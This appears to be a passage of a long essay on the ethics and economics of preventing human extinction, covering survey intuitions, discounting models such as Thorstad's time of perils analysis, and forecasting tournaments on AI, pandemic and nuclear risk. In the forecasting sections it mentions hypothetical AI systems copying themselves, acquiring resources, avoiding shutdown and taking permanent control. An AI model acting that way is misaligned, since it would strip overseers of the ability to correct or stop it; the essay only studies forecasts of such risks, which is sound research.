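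One group judged the same catastrophes happening to zebras instead of humans, and the share who saw extinction as the bigger step rose to about 44%. Another group considered a disaster that killed nobody but left either 80% of people or everyone unable to have children, and the share was about 47%. Both changes make immediate human deaths less prominent, and both roughly doubled support for Parfit's ranking, which fits the researchers' explanation that people focus on the victims. Even when nobody died, though, more than half of the participants did not see extinction as the bigger step.

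Later work makes it less likely that these people see no value in lives that never begin. *Population Ethical Intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reported nine experiments with 5,776 participants and found that people generally thought it good to create a new happy person and bad to create a new unhappy one. That is closer to the total view than to the procreation asymmetry. Perhaps the participants in the extinction experiments valued future lives but gave them much less weight than the lives of people already here, or doubted that the future would be good. Such doubt would help to explain why the share rose to 77% when the researchers stipulated a future without war or crime.

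The same experiments also give a reason not to treat majority intuitions as a theory. Participants cared about average as well as total happiness, so they preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world, as long as the newcomers suffered slightly less than everyone else. Hardly any philosopher would defend that judgement on reflection. When participants were prompted to think more carefully, their preference for greater total welfare became stronger.

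If an ethical theory conflicts with nearly everyone's considered judgement, that conflict needs explaining, so results like these carry some weight. But it is unclear which percentage to use. The 77% figure depends on a future that nobody can guarantee, and the people behind the 23% figure may not have thought about the future at all. Choosing between them requires a view about which considerations ought to matter, which is the question the survey was meant to help answer.

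The percentages are also useful to a democratic government, which needs its citizens' consent as well as good arguments. Most participants in the extinction experiments thought humanity should try to prevent its own extinction, so they may well support paying for pandemic defences or asteroid detection. But a government that justified the spending mainly by the 10^16 people who might live later would be relying on a reason that most participants don't share, at least at first.

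## How the chance of later extinction lowers the value of preventing it now

Someone who sets δ at zero still has to weight each future life by the chance that humanity survives long enough for it to exist, as Chichilnisky and colleagues do. The more dangerous later centuries are, the less we gain by preventing extinction in this one.

### Stern's rate and Ng's objection

Stern's 0.1% a year was a discount of this kind. The 9.5% chance of extinction per century that it implies may sound believable, but at a constant rate the odds get much worse over longer periods:

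| Annual risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Expected future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | Virtually none | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.0045% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 10,000 years |

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2010), in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, called Stern's rate "VERY excessive" and thought it should be below 0.01%. Vertebrate species last 2 to 4 million years on average, and widespread species that can live in many habitats, as humans can, usually last longer. Asteroids a kilometre or more across hit Earth about once every 500,000 years.

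Ng is clearly right about the past. If humans had faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year for 300,000 years, their chance of surviving this long would be about 1 in 10^130. But that record covers hardly any time with nuclear weapons or genetic engineering, so it is weak evidence about the dangers people have created. Ng accepts that modern technology may have raised the risk, but expects people to manage it, if imperfectly.

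Ng also distinguished between dangers that people can reduce and those they can't. A homeowner in bushfire country has less reason to redecorate, because the house may burn down, but more reason to clear the brush around it. Similarly, an uncontrollable risk of extinction makes all long-term investments less attractive, but a risk that people can reduce also gives them a reason to reduce it. Ng complained that climate economists nearly always treated the risk as fixed. Méjean et al., in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, built a model in which climate policy changes the chance of an early extinction, and found that this chance influenced the choice of policy more than climate damages did.

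But clearing the brush is worth less to the homeowner if the house will probably burn down next year anyway. Ng concluded in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016) that a higher probability of extinction may increase or decrease people's willingness to reduce that probability.

### The value of one safer century

Thorstad examines these two effects in a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century brings the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is then

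v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + ... = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction per century (r) is 20%, the whole future is worth four centuries, and if r is 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year, so it reduces the value of the future about as much as a rate of pure time preference (δ) of 0.22% would. Thorstad suggests that opponents of longtermism who can't defend pure time preference could rely on extinction risk instead.

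Now suppose a project reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets this century, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The project is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk cancels out because a greater danger means there is more risk to remove but a proportionately shorter expected future to save. Halving the risk is worth half the value of one century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century's value, because humanity faces the same danger in the next.

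If two projects reduce the risk by the same number of percentage points, the one in the safer world does more good. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05 centuries when r is 20% and 0.5 centuries when r is 2%. Bostrom assumes a billion people are alive at a time, so v is a billion lives. If his cut of one in a hundred million applies only to this century's risk, it is worth 50 lives when r is 20% and 10,000 when r is 0.1%, instead of his figure of 100 million.

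If the danger of extinction is permanently high, it counts against the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value, even though some people cite the danger to support that claim. Thorstad remarks that many people in this debate may have been arguing on behalf of their opponents.

Prevention is still important under this result. With eight billion people alive, v is 800 billion years of life, so reducing this century's risk by 1% of its level is worth 8 billion years of life, or 100 million lives of 80 years each. That would justify a very large budget. But the model rules out the claim that a tiny reduction in risk is worth more than almost anything else.

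One could resist the model by supposing that a project also lowers risk in every later century. If r is 20%, cutting it by 10% forever is still worth only 0.56 centuries, while cutting it by 90% forever is worth 45 centuries. It is hard to think of an institution that could sustain even the 10% cut for thousands of years.

Another way is to assume that later centuries will be better than this one. Thorstad considers value that grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, to its square, or to its cube. Cubic growth could represent people settling space in all directions at a steady speed. The table gives the value, in present centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth:

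| How value grows | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth can produce astronomical values, but mainly when r, the risk of extinction per century, is low. If r is 20%, humanity probably won't last long enough to benefit. Thorstad adds that cubic growth would have to begin soon to make much difference.

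### If the danger is temporary

All of these calculations assume that r never changes. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that technological civilizations pass through a "time of perils", in which they can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to avoid doing so. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period.

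Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth lowers it from 20% to 18%. Surviving this century is worth that century plus, on average, 999 later ones, so the cut is worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 centuries, compared with 0.1 if the risk stays at 20% in every century.

If the perilous period lasts N centuries, humanity also has to survive the other N − 1. With q for the risk per century afterwards, the cut is worth

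f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q)/q

The part before the plus sign is the gain within the perilous period and is never more than f × v. The rest is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, and it shrinks by a fifth with every extra century at 20%:

| Length of the perilous period | Value if later risk is 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
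| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have. Similarly, if humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, it would have about 1 chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty centuries.

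If the danger lasts only one century, a higher present risk no longer lowers the value of prevention. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth the same at any starting level, as in the basic calculation, and cutting it by a tenth of its current level is worth more when the risk is higher. People who think extinction is both likely and astronomically important to prevent can therefore be consistent, but only if they also believe that the danger will end soon and that later risk will be very low.

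The value of a safety measure also depends on how long it lasts. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model to risks that change from year to year and measures that work for any number of years. In one example, the annual risk is 0.22%, which adds up to 20% over a century, and a measure halves it for five years. This raises humanity's chance of surviving the century from 80% to 80.4%, whereas halving the risk for the whole century would raise it to 89.4%. A law that the next government repeals may therefore be worth only a small fraction of what Thorstad's model, which measures time in centuries, suggests.

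### Whether the danger will pass

Sagan was hopeful because humanity might become wiser. Ord develops this idea by comparing humanity to a young person who could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it could reduce risk a hundredfold or more. If all countries united and began to care about everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens', a country with 5% of the world's people would care about twenty times as many people as before. China and India, which each have more than 15%, would care about less than seven times as many.

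Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more precise argument in 2020, using a model of economic growth. In the model, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose if they die, so they move workers and research from producing consumer goods to producing safety. Risk may rise for some centuries, but it eventually falls towards zero.

Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but has two main doubts. First, in the model consumption causes the danger, whereas people who think extinction is likely mostly worry about technology. Technology developed for safety can also be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could push them towards it. Second, Aschenbrenner derives the result for a society that divides its resources in the best possible way, but real countries have an incentive to let others pay for preventing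 extinction.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets at once. But Ord puts the total risk from natural dangers at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, a tiny part of his estimate for all existential risks. A group that could kill everyone on Earth with an engineered virus could well send it to Mars too. Settlements many light years apart would be much safer from one another, but they are probably thousands of years away, and at a 20% risk of extinction per century, humanity would almost certainly have died out by then.

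A better argument is that some dangers come only once. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* uses the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt's distinction between state risks, which last as long as some condition does, and transition risks, which last only while something changes. Nuclear war is a state risk, because it can happen in any year in which countries have the weapons. The arrival of AI far more capable than humans may be a transition risk. The danger may end if humanity survives it, in which case a 10% chance of extinction would leave a 90% chance of a long future. A 10% risk in each of ten centuries would leave only a 35% chance of surviving all ten.

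*Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that some suspected dangers may not exist. If a certain kind of machine is impossible to build, it poses no risk in this century or later.

*The discount rate is not zero*, an essay for a contest that invited criticism of effective altruism, argues that the total risk won't fall very far even if individual dangers pass, because old threats linger, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technologies become cheaper and easier to get. It settles on a long-run risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which gives humanity an expected 8,200 more years and about a trillion more people. Its reasoning seems the right reply to the argument from transition risks, because a series of one-off risks adds up to a permanent one if a new dangerous technology arrives every century.

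Carl Shulman, replying to that essay, argues that a rich, technologically advanced civilization could bring the risk close to zero. Cheap detection and sterilization could stop engineered diseases, and small supply chains could recover quickly after a disaster. States could also jointly build AI systems to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction, perhaps for billions of years. Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reducing the risk this far, to perhaps one in a million per century.

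Another commenter doubted that friendly AI systems could fend off hostile ones so reliably, and thought this danger alone might amount to 1% to 5% per century. Shulman answered that a rogue system would emerge in a world already full of friendly ones, which would vastly outnumber it. Thorstad leaves AI out of his case against the hypothesis because it raises too many questions for one paper. This omission is large because Shulman's mechanism is the only one of these that could plausibly reduce the risk both soon and permanently. But the mechanism requires institutions that nobody has built, so it only makes the hypothesis a serious possibility.

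### Three errors in published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction are far too high. One mistake is to confuse the risk over all of history with the risk in a single century. Bostrom's risk reduction of one in a hundred million gains 100 million lives only if it adds that much to humanity's chance of lasting a billion years. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting so long, the risk must average less than about two in a million per century, which is around 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20% per century.

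People today can't make their distant successors careful. If this generation runs a 10% risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk for the average risk per generation to be one in a million. Bostrom's arithmetic is correct if the future after this century is already safe, but he leaves that large assumption unstated.

Another mistake is to ignore the other dangers that would remain. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what it would cost to save a year of life by spending $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophes. They assumed that this would reduce the danger by 1% of its level, and that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which makes 10^16 years of life. One of their three models puts the risk of a biological extinction at between 0.005% and 0.014% per century. At the higher figure the sum is

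$250 billion ÷ (0.00014 × 0.01 × 10^16) ≈ $18 per year of life

At the lower figure it is $50. Thorstad then assumes a total risk of 20% per century, nearly all of it from other causes. Even if the spending reduces biological risk by 1% in every century, most of those 10^16 years will probably never happen, and the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, surviving it gains 10^12/0.2 = 5 × 10^12 years of life in expectation, and the cost becomes

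$250 billion ÷ (0.00014 × 0.01 × 5 × 10^12) ≈ $35,000 per year of life

or $100,000 at the lower figure. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

The recalculation depends heavily on the 20% risk continuing. If total risk fell to 0.1% after this century, the same spending would buy a year of life for about $180 to $500, far less than $35,000 but still more than the benchmark. A later risk of 0.01% would bring the cost below $100. So this estimate depends on a fairly strong form of the time of perils hypothesis.

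The remaining mistake is to assume, as estimates of future lives often do, that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries and many others. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if women have 1.66 children on average, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion future lives, Bostrom's cut in extinction risk is worth 300 lives.

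Projecting one birth rate over many centuries is risky, and Thorstad discusses two reasons why birth rates might recover. Groups that have many children could become a larger share of the population, or technology could make raising children easier. He replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. These replies are fair, but they leave some chance of recovery, and even a 1% chance of a population of ten billion lasting a million years adds 10^12 expected lives. Unless we are almost certain of the projection, it therefore lowers the estimate by less than comparing the two totals suggests.

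Even if people settle space, the value of preventing extinction now depends on how fast they spread. In a model by Tarsney, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and preventing extinction does more good than global health spending if the risk of later extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before sending people to the next star, about five light years away. The risk then has to be below about 0.15% per century.

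### Averaging over unknown risks

Thorstad's formulas take the level of risk as known, but nobody knows it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk is 20% or 0.1% in every century. The future would be worth 4 centuries at the higher risk and 999 at the lower, so its expected value is about 500 centuries, nearly all of it from the lower risk. Averaging the two risks first, to about 10%, would wrongly give a value of nine centuries. The higher of the Green Book's discount rates likewise contributed almost nothing to the weight of distant benefits.

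*Extinction risk and longtermism* applies this reasoning to Stern's and Ng's estimates of annual extinction risk, 0.1% and 0.01%. Someone who finds the two equally credible should give humanity an 18% chance of surviving another 10,000 years. At a constant rate halfway between them, the chance would be only 0.4%.

This is a strong objection to using one pessimistic rate for the whole future, but it doesn't by itself restore the astronomical value thesis. In the simple model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries at every level of r, so averaging over different levels still gives 0.1. The average rises only if later risk might be lower than present risk. Suppose this century's risk is 20%, and later risk is equally likely to stay there or to fall to 0.1%. The cut is worth 0.1 centuries if risk stays at 20% and 20 centuries if it falls, which averages to about 10.

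The defender of astronomical value therefore only needs the time of perils hypothesis to be possible, not probable. The essay suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, though its author admits that this is only a subjective judgement. With a 5% chance that risk falls to 0.1% after this century, the cut is worth about 1.1 centuries. If risk might fall to Shulman's one in a million, a 5% chance makes the cut worth 1,000 centuries, and even a 0.5% chance makes it worth 100.

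Thorstad's objections seem strong enough to leave the hypothesis far from certain, but not to lower its probability below 0.5%. So his models change the argument more than they defeat it. Most of the expected value of preventing extinction now comes from the possibility that humanity will soon be safe for an extremely long time. Anyone who rejects the large estimates of that value has to either show that this possibility is extraordinarily unlikely or refuse to let an unlikely outcome dominate the decision.

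### Extinction risk and impatience

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that believing in a high risk of extinction could make people less willing to prevent it. Their model separates the yearly chance that an individual dies from the yearly chance that everyone does. Suppose these are 1% and 0.1%. People who care only about themselves discount next year's consumption by about 1.1%, because either event would stop them enjoying it. People who care as much about their descendants as themselves discount it by only 0.1% if births replace deaths, because someone in the family will still be there to benefit unless everyone dies.

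If people come to believe that the extinction risk is 1% a year, the selfish discount rate rises from 1.1% to 2%, but the family's rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater danger makes people more impatient and long-term investments less attractive, including those in preventing extinction. Neglecting prevention would then increase the danger further. They think this may help explain why governments spend so little on pandemics, climate change and the risks of AI.

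They allow one exception, for cases where people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. This seems to cover most of the spending in question, since nobody would pay for pandemic defences without expecting them to work. Ng's homeowner likewise gives up on redecorating but still clears the brush. The paradox applies better to slow projects, such as basic research that might make the world safer in eighty years if people are still alive to use it.

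Adding a percentage point to people's discount rates for the risk of extinction would probably also have little effect on ordinary behaviour. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of many experiments in which adults already discounted the future by about 33% a year on average.

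## How likely the threats are, and who disagrees

Thorstad's examples use a risk of 20% per century because prominent writers on existential risk have given figures about that high. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at one in six. Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each. These were personal judgements, and Ord warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

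Other informed people have given very different estimates. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk from pandemics at 1 in 22,000, and Ord's figure is more than 700 times higher. Theirs covers only extinction, but that probably explains only part of the gap. Since 2020, hundreds of experts and experienced forecasters have answered similar questions, and their estimates still differ widely.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

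The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tested whether people who disagree about these dangers could persuade one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 experts on particular threats or on existential risk in general, and 80 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them both in separate teams of experts and superforecasters and in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments.

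Accurate forecasts of extinction are hard to reward because no forecaster would survive to be paid. The tournament's organizers instead mostly paid participants for things such as accurate forecasts of smaller events, arguments that persuaded others, and correct guesses about what other participants would predict. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers whether bad incentives could explain away the results and concludes that they can't.

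The table shows the median forecasts beside Ord's figures. Some of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| Threat | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |
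| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Ord's figures cover more outcomes and a longer period, so they should be the highest in every row if everyone judged the dangers alike. But the experts' figure for nuclear war is more than five times Ord's. Ord and the superforecasters also rank the dangers differently. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war.

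Alexander notes that the experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts where good records existed, such as on ordinary pandemics or global warming, but disagreed about events that have never happened. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowing a lot about machine learning doesn't help much in forecasting nuclear winter, so part of the disagreement probably comes from people's general sense of how fragile the world is.

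The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and often worry about extinction. Only 9% of the superforecasters had. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' 6% is therefore weak evidence of what nuclear or AI specialists in general believe.

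Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had methodically weighed clues about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought and faced little risk of soon being embarrassed by events. In support, Karger and colleagues point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the long run and overestimated how worried others were. The same explanation could apply to the superforecasters, but this evidence is only about the people most worried about AI.

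### Who has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that result and the results of three standard tests of AI models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

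Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risk. So the experts' better forecasts about AI don't show that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. They expected fast progress in climate technology too, and there they were further off than the superforecasters. The median expert expected machines to be capturing 600,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 320,000. The actual figure was 10,000. Perhaps the experts simply expect technology to advance quickly, and AI happened to do so.

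More recent forecasts may also prove too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy research whom the institute now surveys regularly. In April and May 2026, panel members forecast the longest software tasks, measured by how long they would take a human expert, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported that a new model had already reached 3.1 hours.

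Superforecasters have also become less sceptical about what AI will be able to do. In the same survey, experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, AI will be able to do nearly all non-physical work as well as skilled professionals. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047, three years earlier than the median expert. So people who now agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree about whether it will kill everyone.

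### Newer surveys of AI experts

For some years the most quoted figure for AI was 5%, from a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The survey had four versions of a question about extinction or something similarly bad, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median answer was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. Critics argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey overstated these risks.

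One objection is that people will give a probability of extinction when a survey asks for one, even if the idea had never worried them. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an anonymous blog post, contrasts the median estimate of 5% with a University College London survey that let researchers name their own fears, in which only 3% named extinction. But the two results are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a one in twenty chance of killing everyone and still mention fraud or surveillance first, because those are happening now.

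The newest large set of forecasts, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), dates from May and June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. They did this for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

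| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

A catastrophe on this scale could leave billions of people alive. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 3%, a quarter of the 12% they gave for catastrophe, so these forecasts may imply an extinction risk of a few per cent at most. Even so, the risk in the slow scenario is far higher than the risk Greaves and MacAskill assumed for pandemics.

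### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Many people thought the 2022 tournament had failed to change minds because participants had too little time for too many questions. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people and one subject, AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. Eleven participants were "concerned" and had been recommended by people in effective altruism. The other eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read, wrote and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view.

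The concerned participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

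Participants also looked for events by 2030 that could change their minds. They estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The table gives each group's medians. The figure before the slash is the risk if the event happens, and the figure after it is the risk if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: AI risk | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: AI risk |
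|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers declare war on each other and fight for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
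| AI solves new mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. This is less closed-minded than it sounds, because a change of mind among people whose judgement they trust would suggest that something important had come to light. But it makes it hard for either group to persuade the other. The question of what the testers would conclude about AI was among the best for bringing the groups together, yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. New mathematics from AI would hardly change anyone's view of the risk, so AI's recent achievements in mathematics do little to settle this dispute.

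The sceptics could not have expected to raise their estimates much, because to be consistent they had to think strong evidence of danger was unlikely to appear. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can see at most a one in ten chance of soon putting it at 1%, since a 10% chance of a 1% risk is already a 0.1% risk.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either, since each group could list the other's main arguments accurately. Disbelief in powerful AI also explains little of it, since the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups expected very different consequences. When asked when AI would have as much power over humans as humans have over other species, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

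The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low wellbeing. So the sceptics were not especially confident that AI would turn out well. Their shorter-term estimate of existential catastrophe was low partly because they thought killing everyone would be very hard, especially within seventy-odd years. The study's definition also helped keep that estimate low, because it required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. It left out a comfortable but permanent loss of control to AI, which could count as existential on Bostrom's definition.

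### What a number means without a track record

When a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rains on about 30% of such days. Nobody can do this for human extinction. Even reaching the year 2100 safely would tell us little about who was right, as Alexander points out. Suppose someone now thinks the tournament's 3% and 0.38% for AI equally credible. If humanity survives, their confidence in the lower figure should rise to

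0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%

The estimates can also depend heavily on how people are asked for them. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) rather than percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. People may associate percentages with ordinary events like elections, and long odds with lotteries. An institute employee thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the wording, which is plausible, but the reader replied that even a much smaller effect could change their estimates greatly.

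A figure like 3% describes how confident somebody is. Other people can examine the reasons for it and check that it fits with the person's other beliefs, but they can't yet test its accuracy. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures and take the whole range of estimates seriously, but not to favour low figures over high ones.

Many sceptics, however, think the burden of proof is on those who predict disaster. In their view, extinction requires a long series of unlikely steps, and theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. If there are six steps, and each has a 60% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the risk is 0.6^6, or about 5%. Some people who are worried about extinction reply that survival also requires many things to go right. If ten separate projects develop dangerous AI, and each has a 97% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, the chance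 that they all do is 0.97^10, or about 74%, which leaves a risk of about 26%.

Both sums are correct, and choosing between them depends on how one expects AI to develop. The sceptics also took as their precedent the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Neither precedent is clearly the right comparison for something that has never existed, so calling one the default doesn't settle who has the burden of proof.

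It seems better to let the burden depend on the decision. A government needs less evidence to pay for safety research than to ban a technology. Several sceptics would probably agree, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". (The median sceptic's figure was about a tenth of that, and whether such small chances should guide policy is a separate dispute about expected value.)

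### Facts or values

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups differed mainly in what they expected to happen and which kinds of argument they trusted. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Why They Disagree*, a study of nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many researchers and executives have talked about AI. They used AI language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

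Guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk. In the September 2026 version of the paper, 40.1% of the root disagreements about existential risk concern causes, 25.7% forecasts, 19% current facts, and only 11.1% values.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about the danger from AI. LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks people exaggerate it. He expects AI to improve gradually, with defences keeping pace and friendly systems containing harmful ones. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent machine, and answers that one failure could be final.

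Speakers often don't state their values, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the extraction seems fairly reliable. The method can also detect disagreements about values where they are prominent. In arguments about AI companions, values accounted for about a third of disagreements, although that sample was small.

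The more important limitation is that the guests mostly discussed whether AI is dangerous and whether people can control it, which are largely factual matters. Two people can agree that extinction would be unacceptable but disagree about how much anyone should give up to make it slightly less likely. Koçak and colleagues have good evidence that the disagreement about the size of the danger is mostly factual, but their evidence doesn't cover the disagreement about how much priority it deserves.

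Reducing the risk from AI may deserve priority even if that risk is low. A 0.1% risk was enough for Greaves and MacAskill to conclude that AI safety work could save 100 lives per $100, and the median sceptic's final estimate was 0.12%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought extinction from AI was far less likely than the experts did, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk.

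Values can make a much larger difference than estimates of probability. The concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. But counting Bostrom's future lives as well as living people makes preventing extinction more than a million times as valuable, if humanity would otherwise be safe.

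## Tiny chances of vast benefits and unknown consequences

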